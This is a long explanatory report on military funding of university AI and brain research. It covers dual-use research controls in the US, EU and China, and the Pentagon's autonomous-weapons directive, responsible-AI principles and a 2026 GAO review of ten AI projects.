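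These calls are good evidence of what DARPA hoped to build, but weaker evidence for the argument about basic research, because anyone who answered a call for more lethality would have known it wasn't pure science.

### Why the influence is mutual

Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment", because researchers also influence the Pentagon. Scientists learn to present their interests as military problems, and officials adopt whatever methods are fashionable in universities. When officials revised a 2013 Minerva call, they changed "belief formation", a social science topic, to "belief propagation", the name of a then-popular algorithm. A 2024 MURI topic was devoted to generative adversarial networks, a technique academics had already made famous, which pits two neural networks against each other to learn to produce realistic data.

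The reversal on deep learning fits this account. Pentagon officials resisted the method for years, then accepted it as it succeeded elsewhere. The Pentagon had not invented it or pushed universities toward it. This history makes it hard to say who set the agenda, and the team does not claim that the Pentagon simply dictated it. Gururaja acknowledges that military funding partly supports his work, though not this study.

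The biggest gap in the study is that calls show only what an agency hoped to buy. Awards to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh help fill that gap. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2019) reported that the Army was investing $72 million in AI research there. The university said the work would be "fundamental research to develop robust operational solutions" for processing intelligence, which is close to the mixture of aims the team found in the calls.

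PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news organization, found that other awards to the university included more than $13 million for threat-recognition tools that could increase a soldier's "lethality and survivability", about $8.6 million for an artificial lung, and $780,000 for mathematical work on networks. Citing only the first of these awards, or only the other two, would give a misleading picture of the university.

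### Where Carnegie Mellon draws its lines

Carnegie Mellon has depended on military money since ARPA made it one of the first centers of AI. According to Widder and colleagues, 42 percent of its research funding comes from the Pentagon. PublicSource reports a similar share for fiscal 2022, nearly $200 million of $466 million.

Carnegie Mellon University's main rule concerns secrecy. Its *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) bars academic departments from research that is classified or that requires a delay of more than six months before publication. That work belongs in "semi-autonomous" units, chiefly the Software Engineering Institute. Professors can take part only as consultants or on leave from their departments. Restricted work cannot count toward a student's degree or a professor's promotion until the sponsor releases it. A research council reviews all restricted projects annually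 and reports to faculty and students.

These rules protect students and keep the departments open, but they do not address the purpose of the research. A professor could develop a better way to select bombing targets in a department, as long as the results were publishable, while a secret project to protect hospitals from hackers would have to move elsewhere. According to PublicSource's *Whose drone is this?*, students who met the university's vice provost for research in 2018 said the office checked where classified work took place, not whether it was moral.

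When PublicSource examined Carnegie Mellon University's active Pentagon contracts, more than $1 billion of the roughly $1.1 billion total went to the Software Engineering Institute, the unit where secrecy is allowed. In 2025 the Pentagon renewed the institute's contract for five years, with a ceiling of $1.5 billion, according to the university. The institute had also worked on software that summarized drone video, which it compared to Project Maven in its own materials. While Google employees were demanding that their company leave Maven, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that the project regularly sought Carnegie Mellon's advice.

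Carnegie Mellon's claim that it does no weapons research depends on what counts as a weapon. Widder and colleagues note that its School of Computer Science considered Crusher, a self-driving military vehicle, acceptable because the university had not mounted weapons on it.

A rule about purpose can be just as easy to satisfy. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* policy bars programs whose "sole or primary purpose" is to destroy human life. That would stop a university from designing a bomb, but like Google's former pledge, it might permit a vehicle or camera that soldiers later used in an attack, because the designers could truthfully give another main purpose.

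### What happens when the money changes

Unlike funding calls, sudden changes in funding can show whether grants alter research. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) studies the decline in Pentagon support for universities after 1970. The first review under the Mansfield Amendment had cut little, but by the mid-1970s the Pentagon's university funding had fallen by nearly two-thirds, and it never fully recovered.

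Universities ended up with fewer scientists, produced fewer PhDs and published less research. Young scientists who had Pentagon money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, often for industry. The United States also lost some of its lead in fields that had relied on the Pentagon. So civilian sponsors did not take over all of the abandoned work, and military money had supported research that would otherwise have been smaller or not have happened.

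The study is less useful on openness. Some of the scientists who lost Pentagon money became more likely to patent, so a university that gives up military funding will not necessarily see its former researchers share more. In the areas most exposed to the cuts, defense patents that drew on science rose at first but fell in the long run. This suggests that university research had been useful to the military, even if the benefits took years to appear.

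These results show how much research was done and who did it, but not whether a physicist with a Navy grant asked different questions from one with a civilian grant. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) comes closer to that question, though it is not about defense grants. It used millions of funding and publication records and found that scientists in the United States changed topics in response to tensions with China, and that this offset some of their funding losses. Scientists evidently change topics under financial and political pressure, but these scientists may also have been trying to avoid suspicion.

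Evidence on later military use is also mixed. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (2022), Schmid, Riebe and Reuter traced citations between European patents and found little movement of AI between civilian and defense inventions. But patent citations don't capture AI that spreads through published papers and free software, which are probably the easiest ways for an army to obtain university AI.

The Pentagon can also steer research by canceling it. In March 2025 it ended more than $360 million in grants, many on subjects such as climate change and diversity, because they were "inconsistent with the priorities of the DoD", according to Jauregui-Volpe's *Defense Department Announces More Than $360 Million in Grant Cancellations*. Researchers lost grants they had won under the previous administration, regardless of the quality of their work.

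### The case for taking the money

Defenders of military funding start with the benefits. The Science Coalition's *Enhancing National Security and Protecting the Homeland* (2025), a statement from a group of research universities, credits federal investment in university research with GPS, advanced radar and AI. Emelia Probasco, a veteran and CSET researcher, told PublicSource that the work is often "far removed" from weapons and that much of it "never sees a conflict". Military-funded research at universities like Carnegie Mellon is also open, so critics can inspect it and civilians can use it.

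The military has even funded research on alternatives to war. Science writer John Horgan's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* cites Gene Sharp, a political scientist who received ARPA support in 1968 for work on nonviolent resistance. Sharp's books reportedly inspired movements that brought down governments in Serbia and Tunisia.

Probasco also thinks universities would do more harm by withdrawing, because a democracy needs people who disagree openly and publish evidence. Many researchers believe that their country has a right to defend itself and that they have a duty to help. A university that banned military grants would prevent them from acting on that belief. Jack Ruina, who led ARPA when it hired Licklider, made a related argument in the 1980s in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. He had deep doubts about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President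 Reagan's missile-defense program, but urged "extreme caution" in restricting university research or pressuring colleagues who took the program's money.

Gross and colleagues' findings strengthen the defenders' case, since they suggest that refusing Pentagon money on a large scale would leave universities with less science. But they do not show that the money must come from the Pentagon. Congress could give the same sum to a civilian agency, although it did not fully replace the Pentagon money in the 1970s.

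### The case for refusing it

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers decided in the late 1970s never to take military funding. After his PhD, the only research money he could find was for developing smart cruise missiles, according to Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin. He turned it down and later refused all military grants, including those for harmless work. He accepted that the military pays for "virtuous research", but said his refusal was "a testimony, and a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful".

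Kuipers went on to lead the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin, so refusal did not end his career. It probably did not slow the military either. When an agency has several proposals for every grant, as the Pentagon did in 1971, it can fund the next one on the list, so someone who refuses in order to stop a weapon needs many colleagues to do the same. This does not undercut Kuipers's reasoning, because he wanted to persuade other people, not to deprive the Pentagon of his labor.

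Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia want that kind of collective refusal. They argue that even basic research under a military grant makes the partnership seem normal and helps people and knowledge move between universities and weapons makers. They recommend seeking money from civilian agencies, foundations and crowdfunding instead. For researchers who cannot avoid military money, they suggest examining how their work serves military aims and looking for collective ways to "sabotage" it. Sabotage is hard to defend for anyone who has accepted a grant and promised to do the work honestly, and it could endanger people who rely on the results.

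Refusing military funding is harder for some researchers than for others. A tenured professor can wait for another grant, but a student whose salary depends on an adviser's Army contract may have to leave the laboratory. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, bars military money from his laboratory but told PublicSource that many colleagues could not afford to do so. He opposes a university-wide rule, partly because other research can also cause harm, and would rather teach students to judge for themselves.

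Critics also worry about universities' dependence on military funding. *Higher Ed's Bad Bargain* (2025), in Jewish Currents, argues that universities must break with the military to protect academic freedom. In June 2025, three university associations and 12 institutions sued the Pentagon after it moved to cut its reimbursement rate for universities. A university in a funding dispute with the Pentagon may hesitate to criticize it on other matters.

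The Nation complains that campuses have stopped debating military research even as it returns to them. In 2019, for example, the Air Force put $15 million into an AI program on MIT's main campus, where officers work alongside faculty and students. MIT called this "service to the nation". The magazine overstates the silence, since students at Carnegie Mellon held rallies and questioned administrators, though they did not persuade the university to give up its military funding.

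### Responsibility for open results

The military can use what a researcher publishes even if the researcher refuses its grants. Most discussion of this problem concerns successful models, but *When Failures Travel*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that published failures can also help the military. A military laboratory that reads about an abandoned dataset or a model's weaknesses can avoid repeating the mistake. The paper is a preliminary analysis and does not measure how often this happens. The "one small problem" calls suggest one way it could happen, since officials who knew where deep learning failed could pay other scientists to fix those failures.

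Hiding failures would probably be worse, because soldiers and civilians are in more danger if an army buys software without knowing that a small change in the weather can make it fail. Civilian users also need to know about such failures.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers should lead technical work on arms control, including ways to verify that countries keep their agreements, and should draw on the experience of nuclear deterrence. Scientists who object to some military uses could then do more than withhold their labor, though governments would still have to agree on limits worth verifying.

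*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) addresses AI weapons that choose targets or make battlefield decisions. It warns that as armies come to rely on civilian models and computing centers, universities and even individual researchers could become lawful military targets. It recommends that each institution publish rules for keeping civilian research independent and consider creating boards to review the military implications of AI projects, similar to those for biosafety and human subjects.

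Such a board could ask the question that Carnegie Mellon's secrecy rule leaves out. It would struggle with basic research, whose uses nobody can reliably predict, and it could interfere with the academic freedom that Ruina defended. But it could often start from the funding call itself, because in many of the calls that Widder and colleagues collected, the sponsor described how it hoped to use the results.

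## Dual-use controls on brain and AI research, 2012–2026

Biologists who work with dangerous germs answer to boards that consider how someone might misuse their results. The rules that require this review cover very little brain research or AI. Governments rely mainly on export controls for those fields, and the European Union has also reserved its main research funds for civilian projects.

### Lists of germs and experiments

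In 2011 two US-funded research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A federal advisory board first wanted the teams to leave out key details, then agreed they could publish. In March 2012, near the end of that dispute, the government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning biological research that someone could directly misuse to do serious and widespread harm.

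The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required a full review only for projects that matched two lists. The first named 15 germs and toxins, including Ebola, smallpox, anthrax and highly pathogenic bird flu. The second named seven effects, such as making a germ spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. Making Ebola more contagious would therefore require a full review, while doing the same to an unlisted virus would not.

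The funding agency decided whether a matching project met the definition, and then agreed on safeguards with the researchers. These could include a different experiment, tighter laboratory security or limits on what the team published. If those were not enough, the agency could ask the team to withhold details, classify the research or stop funding it. The policy covered only unclassified projects, excluding secret military biology.

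The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) lengthened both lists and created a stricter category for experiments that might produce a germ capable of causing a pandemic. The lead scientist made the first assessment, a committee of at least five people at the institution checked it, and the funding agency had to approve a safety plan. For possible pandemic germs, a panel from the wider federal department also reviewed the proposal. Its members could not report to the head of the office that wanted to fund the work, and they had to find that no safer method would answer the question equally well. A DARPA program manager does not need approval from a comparable panel before starting a brain-implant program.

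### From lists to a ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. He also ordered them to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ or toxin more harmful in one of seven ways. The deadline passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported, and the White House did not approve one until July 20, 2026.

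The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) only partly makes the shift it describes, from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. It drops the list of germs and covers any microbe or toxin that can cause harm, but its seven forbidden outcomes closely match the seven effects on the 2012 list. Reviewers must also judge whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The new approach closes the gap for unlisted viruses but makes it harder for scientists to know in advance whether an experiment is allowed.

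The earlier policies mostly managed risky experiments, while the 2026 policy bars federal funding for any that meet the definition. It also bars funding for life-science research in "countries of concern". A single independent body reviews borderline proposals and can audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not risky. Scientists whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The penalties are also much harsher. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

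The policy applies to the Pentagon as well as civilian agencies, but officials can request a faster review for research that is "critical to national security". Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal health agency ASPR, states that the policy is not meant to impede basic research or its publication. The effect on science is not yet clear because the 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies set up the new reviews.

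### Why brain devices and AI fall outside

Every version of the policy applies only to research involving a germ or toxin. Neuroscience counts as life science, but an electrode is not a biological agent. A neuroscientist would need a review to make botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, harder to detect, but not to build a stimulator that clouded a prisoner's judgment. An ethics board would still have to approve any tests of the stimulator on people.

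AI gets slightly more attention. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to review computer models that could help someone design a dangerous germ. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless a foreign institution or person "of concern" takes part. The policy applies once someone proposes to make such an agent. A White House group will monitor how AI and biology are combining, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

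Waiting to regulate until a physical germ exists makes some sense, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and a person who wants to build it usually has to order DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking Congress to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and keep records. Military software has no such later step, because once a program can pick out vehicles in drone video, an army can copy and use it without ordering anything that a supplier could refuse to sell.

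### Export controls and the inquiry into brain interfaces

Export controls require a license to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers. They also apply inside the United States, where telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as a "deemed export", even if both people work in the same laboratory.

Universities avoid most of these controls through an exemption for fundamental research. According to the National Academies, President Reagan directed in 1985 that the products of such research should "remain unrestricted" as far as possible. Export rules similarly exempt results that researchers are free to publish and intend to publish. The exemption doesn't cover equipment, so a team may publish the design of a brain decoder and still need a license to ship a controlled recording device to a colleague abroad.

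In 2018 Congress told the Commerce Department to find and control "emerging" technologies essential to national security. The department listed brain-computer interfaces as a candidate that November and received about 13 comments on the idea. One company warned that overly strict controls would push research to other countries, and cited what had happened to the American satellite industry.

The department asked again in an October 2021 notice in the Federal Register (2021). It thought that brain interfaces might help soldiers make decisions together or operate crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and it wanted to know whether the interfaces could give the United States or an adversary a military advantage. The department acknowledged that perhaps 15 to 30 percent of people could not produce brain signals strong enough to use one. It asked 12 questions, including whether foreign companies already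 sold such devices, whether someone could tamper with the data, and whether controls on software would do more damage than controls on hardware.

The department followed this with a two-day conference in February 2023. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls* (2023), Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said brain interfaces had beneficial uses, such as research on ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes people, but that others were "thinking superman in combat". Jen French, who is paralyzed and uses an implant to move her muscles, urged officials not to fall for hype about enhancement. The head of Blackrock Neurotech, an implant company, said its work had "relied heavily on Chinese citizens" in the United States, so deemed-export rules could hurt the company even if it never sold a device abroad.

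Another official said any control would cover only a "slice" of the technology. His model was a 2020 rule that restricted one kind of software for analyzing satellite and aerial images rather than AI in general. Estevez said he did not know what the department would do. The department has never finalized a rule for brain interfaces, according to the trade publication Neurotech Reports.

The case for a broad control has since weakened. Under the 2018 law, officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), from the US biotechnology commission NSCEB, reports that China became the first country to approve a brain implant for commercial use in March 2026, and that the United States had none on the market. American controls could still deny China particular components, but not the technology as a whole.

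Officials can also act without a special rule. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a $1.7 million penalty against a company that sent neural recording systems to Chinese buyers without a license. The systems record from electrodes in animals' brains and sort the signals of individual neurons. The company broke the law because the buyers were on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. The government suspended the penalty for five years on condition that the company submit an outside audit on time and commit no more export violations.

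### Europe's civilian-only rule

The European Union has instead tried to control the purpose of research. Projects under Horizon 2020, its research program from 2014 to 2020, had to focus exclusively on civilian applications, and the next program kept the rule. Scientists could still develop technology that armies might use, as long as the research had a clear civilian focus.

This rule is nearly the opposite of the Mansfield Amendment, which required American defense research to have a military purpose. It has the same weakness, because a European roboticist could describe a walking robot as a rescue machine without changing its design. The rule also covered only some of the EU's research money, because a separate European Defence Fund has paid for military research since 2021.

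The Human Brain Project, a large EU program that ran from 2013 to 2023, exposed these problems. It built brain atlases, simulations and tools for neurorobotics, which connects computer models of brain circuits to real or simulated robots. Such robots might help explain the movement problems in Parkinson's disease, but better movement and awareness of surroundings would also be useful in a military robot. The project made its platform and software open to other users.

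In 2018 the project's ethics group published an opinion on "responsible dual use". Members of the project explain its reasoning in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020). The group thought the EU's division between civilian and military was out of date, because a police force or intelligence service could also misuse brain research. It also argued that rules about finished goods came too late for early-stage science. It proposed that scientists discuss possible uses with ethicists from the start and throughout the work.

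The project paid people to consult the public, hold "ethics dialogues" with scientists and forecast how others might use its research. The 2020 article came out of one such collaboration with the roboticists, and concluded that neurorobotics was too immature for immediate intervention to be clearly necessary. It does not mention any experiment that the project stopped or tool that it withheld. The opinion gave the scientists a regular occasion to think about misuse, which DARPA's ELSI panels did not always do, but nothing in the article indicates that the ethicists could require changes.

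The EU has moved away from the civilian-only rule. In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper on supporting dual-use research, which included the option of dropping the rule in parts of the next research program. In July 2025 it proposed opening that program, which will run from 2028 to 2034, to dual-use projects. This would let scientists be more candid about military applications, but would remove one of the few reasons European universities had for refusing such work.

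### Advice that binds nobody

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Such recommendations ask governments to pass laws and set policies but do not bind them, so a defense ministry would have to follow this one only if its government turned it into rules.

American guidance has the same limitation. For *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States* (2025), Cabrera, Evereteze and colleagues searched a legal database and the websites of 25 organizations, including DARPA and the Pentagon, for policies issued between 2013 and April 2024. They found eight relevant documents. Seven were nonbinding reports or recommendations, and the eighth was Colorado's privacy law for brain data. Only RAND's 2020 report on brain-computer interfaces was mainly about military use.

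The advice in these documents is often sensible. Most recommended involving ethicists early and throughout, and some recommended spending at least 5 percent of the BRAIN Initiative's budget on ethics, though no fixed share is set aside for it. Several also pointed out that existing oversight is designed for medicine, so it can miss the use of brain data in court or advertising.

The search makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because Cabrera and colleagues looked for policies specifically about neurotechnology and did not count the consent laws and ethics board rules that protect people in any experiment. They also argue that the Federal Trade Commission could already punish companies for handling brain data carelessly or making false claims about a device, and they leave open whether the country needs a special law. However, the commission polices businesses, not military commanders.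 A bill that three senators introduced in September 2025 would only direct the commission to study brain data for a year.

### China's controls

Under a national strategy known as military-civil fusion, China's government encourages universities, companies and the armed forces to share technology and people. A civilian-only rule would work against that strategy. The strategy also makes it hard for foreign exporters to tell civilian customers from military ones, which helps explain why American officials put so much effort into lists of buyers.

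China also restricts exports of some AI technologies, including some speech technology and software that recommends content by analyzing people's data. The government added these technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports in 2020, and companies need a license to export them.

Chinese companies have nevertheless openly released many AI models, which people abroad can download. American universities can share their research just as widely, because the exemption for fundamental research depends on whether scientists are free to publish their results, not on how dangerous the results are.

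### What each approach could have caught

A list works best when officials can name the danger in advance. The 2012 lists would have caught the bird flu experiments, which involved a listed virus and a listed effect, and the Entity List did catch the neural recorders. No list of germs or foreign buyers would have stopped the Army from giving LSD to its prisoners, or the Pentagon from using image-recognition software at home. A narrow list hinders open science little, because most researchers can see that it does not apply to them. A broad one could seriously hinder AI and brain research, where laboratories depend on foreign scientists and almost every project uses the same few methods.

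Rules that restrict research by purpose can exclude projects whose sponsors openly state a prohibited purpose. A civilian-only rule would have excluded DARPA's 2010 request for a battlefield "smart camera" and the plan to end its N3 program with a military demonstration, such as flying a drone by brain signals. It would probably have allowed the memory implant, which had a real medical use. Such a rule leaves scientists free to publish, but it gives applicants a reason not to disclose military uses they foresee. It also makes little sense for the Pentagon, whose job is to fund military research. The Pentagon could instead prohibit particular purposes, such as extracting information from unwilling prisoners.

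Of these designs, only continuing review could respond when a project changes direction. Jan Scheuermann received her brain implant to control a robotic arm, and researchers later connected it to a fighter-jet simulator. Neither a list of pathogens nor a check of the original purpose would have caught that change. A reviewer who followed the project could have asked before the demonstration why the change was happening and what DARPA planned to do next. The reviewer might reasonably have allowed it, since flying a simulator harmed nobody.

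Review takes time and paperwork, and scientists may avoid unusual ideas if each one means another form. Review also achieves little without authority. The Human Brain Project held regular discussions but had no clear power to stop anything, while the 2026 policy on germs requires scientists to halt an experiment that crosses its threshold. A similar duty in military brain or AI research would need a threshold that scientists could recognize, such as the first test on an unwilling person or the first use of a civilian model to select targets. The duty would also have to continue after the grant ends, because armies often find a use for research years after the scientists have finished, and the legal review of a new weapon may cover the finished system but not the research behind it.

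## The Pentagon's responsible-AI rules and how far they are followed, 2012–2026

A 2012 Pentagon directive requires senior approval for certain autonomous weapons before the military starts to develop them and again before troops use them. Between 2020 and 2022 the department added principles and plans for all its AI, but gave them less force than the directive. In October 2026 GAO reported gaps in how ten projects applied these principles and plans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was telling the department to move faster.

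### Weapons that need senior approval

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it under the same title in 2023. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the revision was the first major update.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input, even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. If the operator picks only a model of tank and the weapon finds tanks of that model itself, it is autonomous.

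Both kinds must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version also does neither.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. They check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the developers have a testing plan, and that lawyers have completed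 a preliminary review.

Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research under secretary's place and the three officials decide again. Plans were enough for the first decision, but by the second, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. Someone must be monitoring for changes that could make it fail, and lawyers must have finished their review.

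Many weapons do not need this senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming missiles and other objects, and weapons that only interfere with equipment, for example by jamming it. It does not cover cyber weapons or unarmed platforms. Software that suggests targets for people to approve, such as Project Maven's, does not make a weapon autonomous.

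The 2023 revision added a working group to advise the reviewers and a flow chart to show which weapons need review. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague process into a usable procedure without imposing major new limits. It also dropped a sentence from the 2012 version that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets if they lost contact with their operators, although a weapon designed to do this would now count as autonomous and need review.

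The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 rules, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but another paragraph still requires lawyers to review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

Outsiders know little about how often officials have used the process. According to a 2019 congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through it. When the group asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. The military may have proposed no weapon that needed review, or it may have kept the reviews secret. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which analyzed the revision with Human Rights Watch, argued that the revision could make such weapons easier to develop.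 A clear route to approval probably encourages developers, but it also makes three named officials responsible for the decision.

### Research before formal development

Formal development starts at "Milestone B" in a major program, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product, and after a preliminary design review in smaller ones. By then researchers have usually shown that the main technology works. Work in budget categories 6.1 through 6.4 normally comes before formal development, as do most DARPA programs. A DARPA manager could therefore, with the agreement of two superiors, fund software that selects targets for years before the three senior officials had to consider the weapon.

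Parts of the directive do apply to research. Its design standards cover early work, and the heads of DARPA and other defense agencies may support only weapons that are consistent with the law and those standards. But each agency judges whether its own projects comply. The Pentagon's 1953 consent policy had the same weakness, because it left enforcement to the people who wanted the research done.

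The directive also excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments" from its definition of fielding, so soldiers may try an autonomous weapon before the second review. Testers need this exemption to collect the evidence that reviewers want. The exemption becomes a problem if the military keeps calling a weapon's use an experiment after troops have begun to depend on it.

### Five principles, six tenets and 64 tasks

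In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for all the department's AI:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand how the AI works and can audit its data and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
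- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

The deputy secretary followed in May 2021 with a memo setting out six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, warfighter trust, the life cycle of AI products, the validation of requirements, cooperation with partners, and the AI workforce. The tenets describe what the organization around an AI system should do, whereas the principles mostly describe what the system itself should be like. For example, officials should include responsible AI in the requirements they write for a new system.

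The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, published in 2022, divided the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to particular offices. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was to provide guidance, and the services and agencies were to do the work and find the staff for it. According to the plan, this work would speed up adoption because troops would be more willing to use AI they trusted.

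| Rule | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; senior review of some autonomous weapons from formal development onward | Binds Pentagon officials, though the deputy secretary can waive the senior review |
| Five principles (2020) | All Pentagon AI, from design to use | A policy memo, but the directive requires weapons with AI to follow the principles |
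| Six tenets (2021) | How offices build, buy and oversee AI | A policy memo |
| Implementation plan (2022) | 64 tasks for carrying out the tenets | Assigns work to offices; the directive requires weapons with AI to be consistent with the plan |

None of the four is a law, so a defense secretary can replace them without a vote in Congress. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day," rather than a department instruction. She added that the Pentagon had signaled its staff should implement them.

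### DARPA's attempts to measure ethics

A principle such as "governable" is hard to test until someone decides what counts as passing. DARPA's In the Moment program, which began in 2022, studied decisions on which experts disagree, such as which casualty a medic should treat first. In 2024 Brian Hu and colleagues published 62 triage scenarios from this work, covering six traits, including fairness and a tendency to favor patients who seem more deserving. They showed that instructions alone could make a language model's choices reflect a particular trait. This is useful if commanders want software to decide as a trusted medic would, but they would still have to choose which medic's judgment it should follow.

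ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, extends the idea to autonomous systems in war. In 2024 DARPA chose seven teams, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, to develop benchmarks based on the five principles. The teams build simulations, not weapons, and can gradually make a simulated situation ethically harder. They aim to measure both how difficult the situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. A test might begin with an enemy truck on an empty road, then add a bus, then blur the camera. DARPA also gave the program an ELSI panel.

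Tests like these could show when a system starts making bad decisions, which would help a reviewer more than a promise that it is reliable. But a good score would show only that the system's decisions matched the values its testers had chosen, in the situations they had thought to simulate. The 2023 directive predates ASIMOV and sets no passing score, so the benchmarks would not block a weapon unless officials decided to require them.

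### GAO's review of ten projects

GAO published its review of responsible AI on October 14, 2026. It had surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Special Operations Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency. An official at each answered questions about one project, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents. Some of the projects were at an early stage.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in military operations, and four said they had not. Seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and three did not know whether it would happen. According to NPR, four said their projects' requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes the same finding by saying that four projects had no requirements that matched the tenets.

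The second description suggests that the requirements omitted the tenets rather than contradicted them. The omission still matters because engineers and contractors build what the requirements specify. A contractor with no monitoring requirement has little reason to build monitoring tools unless another rule requires them.

More encouragingly, all ten projects had taken at least one step toward the governance tenet. Nine of the ten organizations had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two obstacles. The Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that companies disclosed too little about the data or algorithms in their proprietary models. Air Force officials may therefore be unable to follow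 the "traceable" principle.

The review also found that the office that is supposed to help was understaffed. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts in its responsible-AI division, including one for an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three. Its officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the rest while the office was being restructured. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

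A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organizations had problems during those months that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others did. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet.

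### What ten answers can show

The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO examined ten of them, fewer than 3 percent, and found a problem in four. It warned that the results do not represent the rest, so it would not be fair to conclude that four in ten Pentagon AI projects ignore the tenets. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, the result would be consistent with a true share from about 12 to 74 percent.

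Even a small sample can show that a problem exists. In 2025, when the tenets had been in place for four years, the officials responding for at least three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor the finished system. These admissions are more believable than the favorable answers because officials have little reason to make their own projects look worse than they are.

The answers about risk are harder to interpret. The six officials who reported risks are not necessarily running the more dangerous projects, because their teams may be doing their jobs well and teams that found no risks may not have looked. It would help to know what the risks were and what each team did about them.

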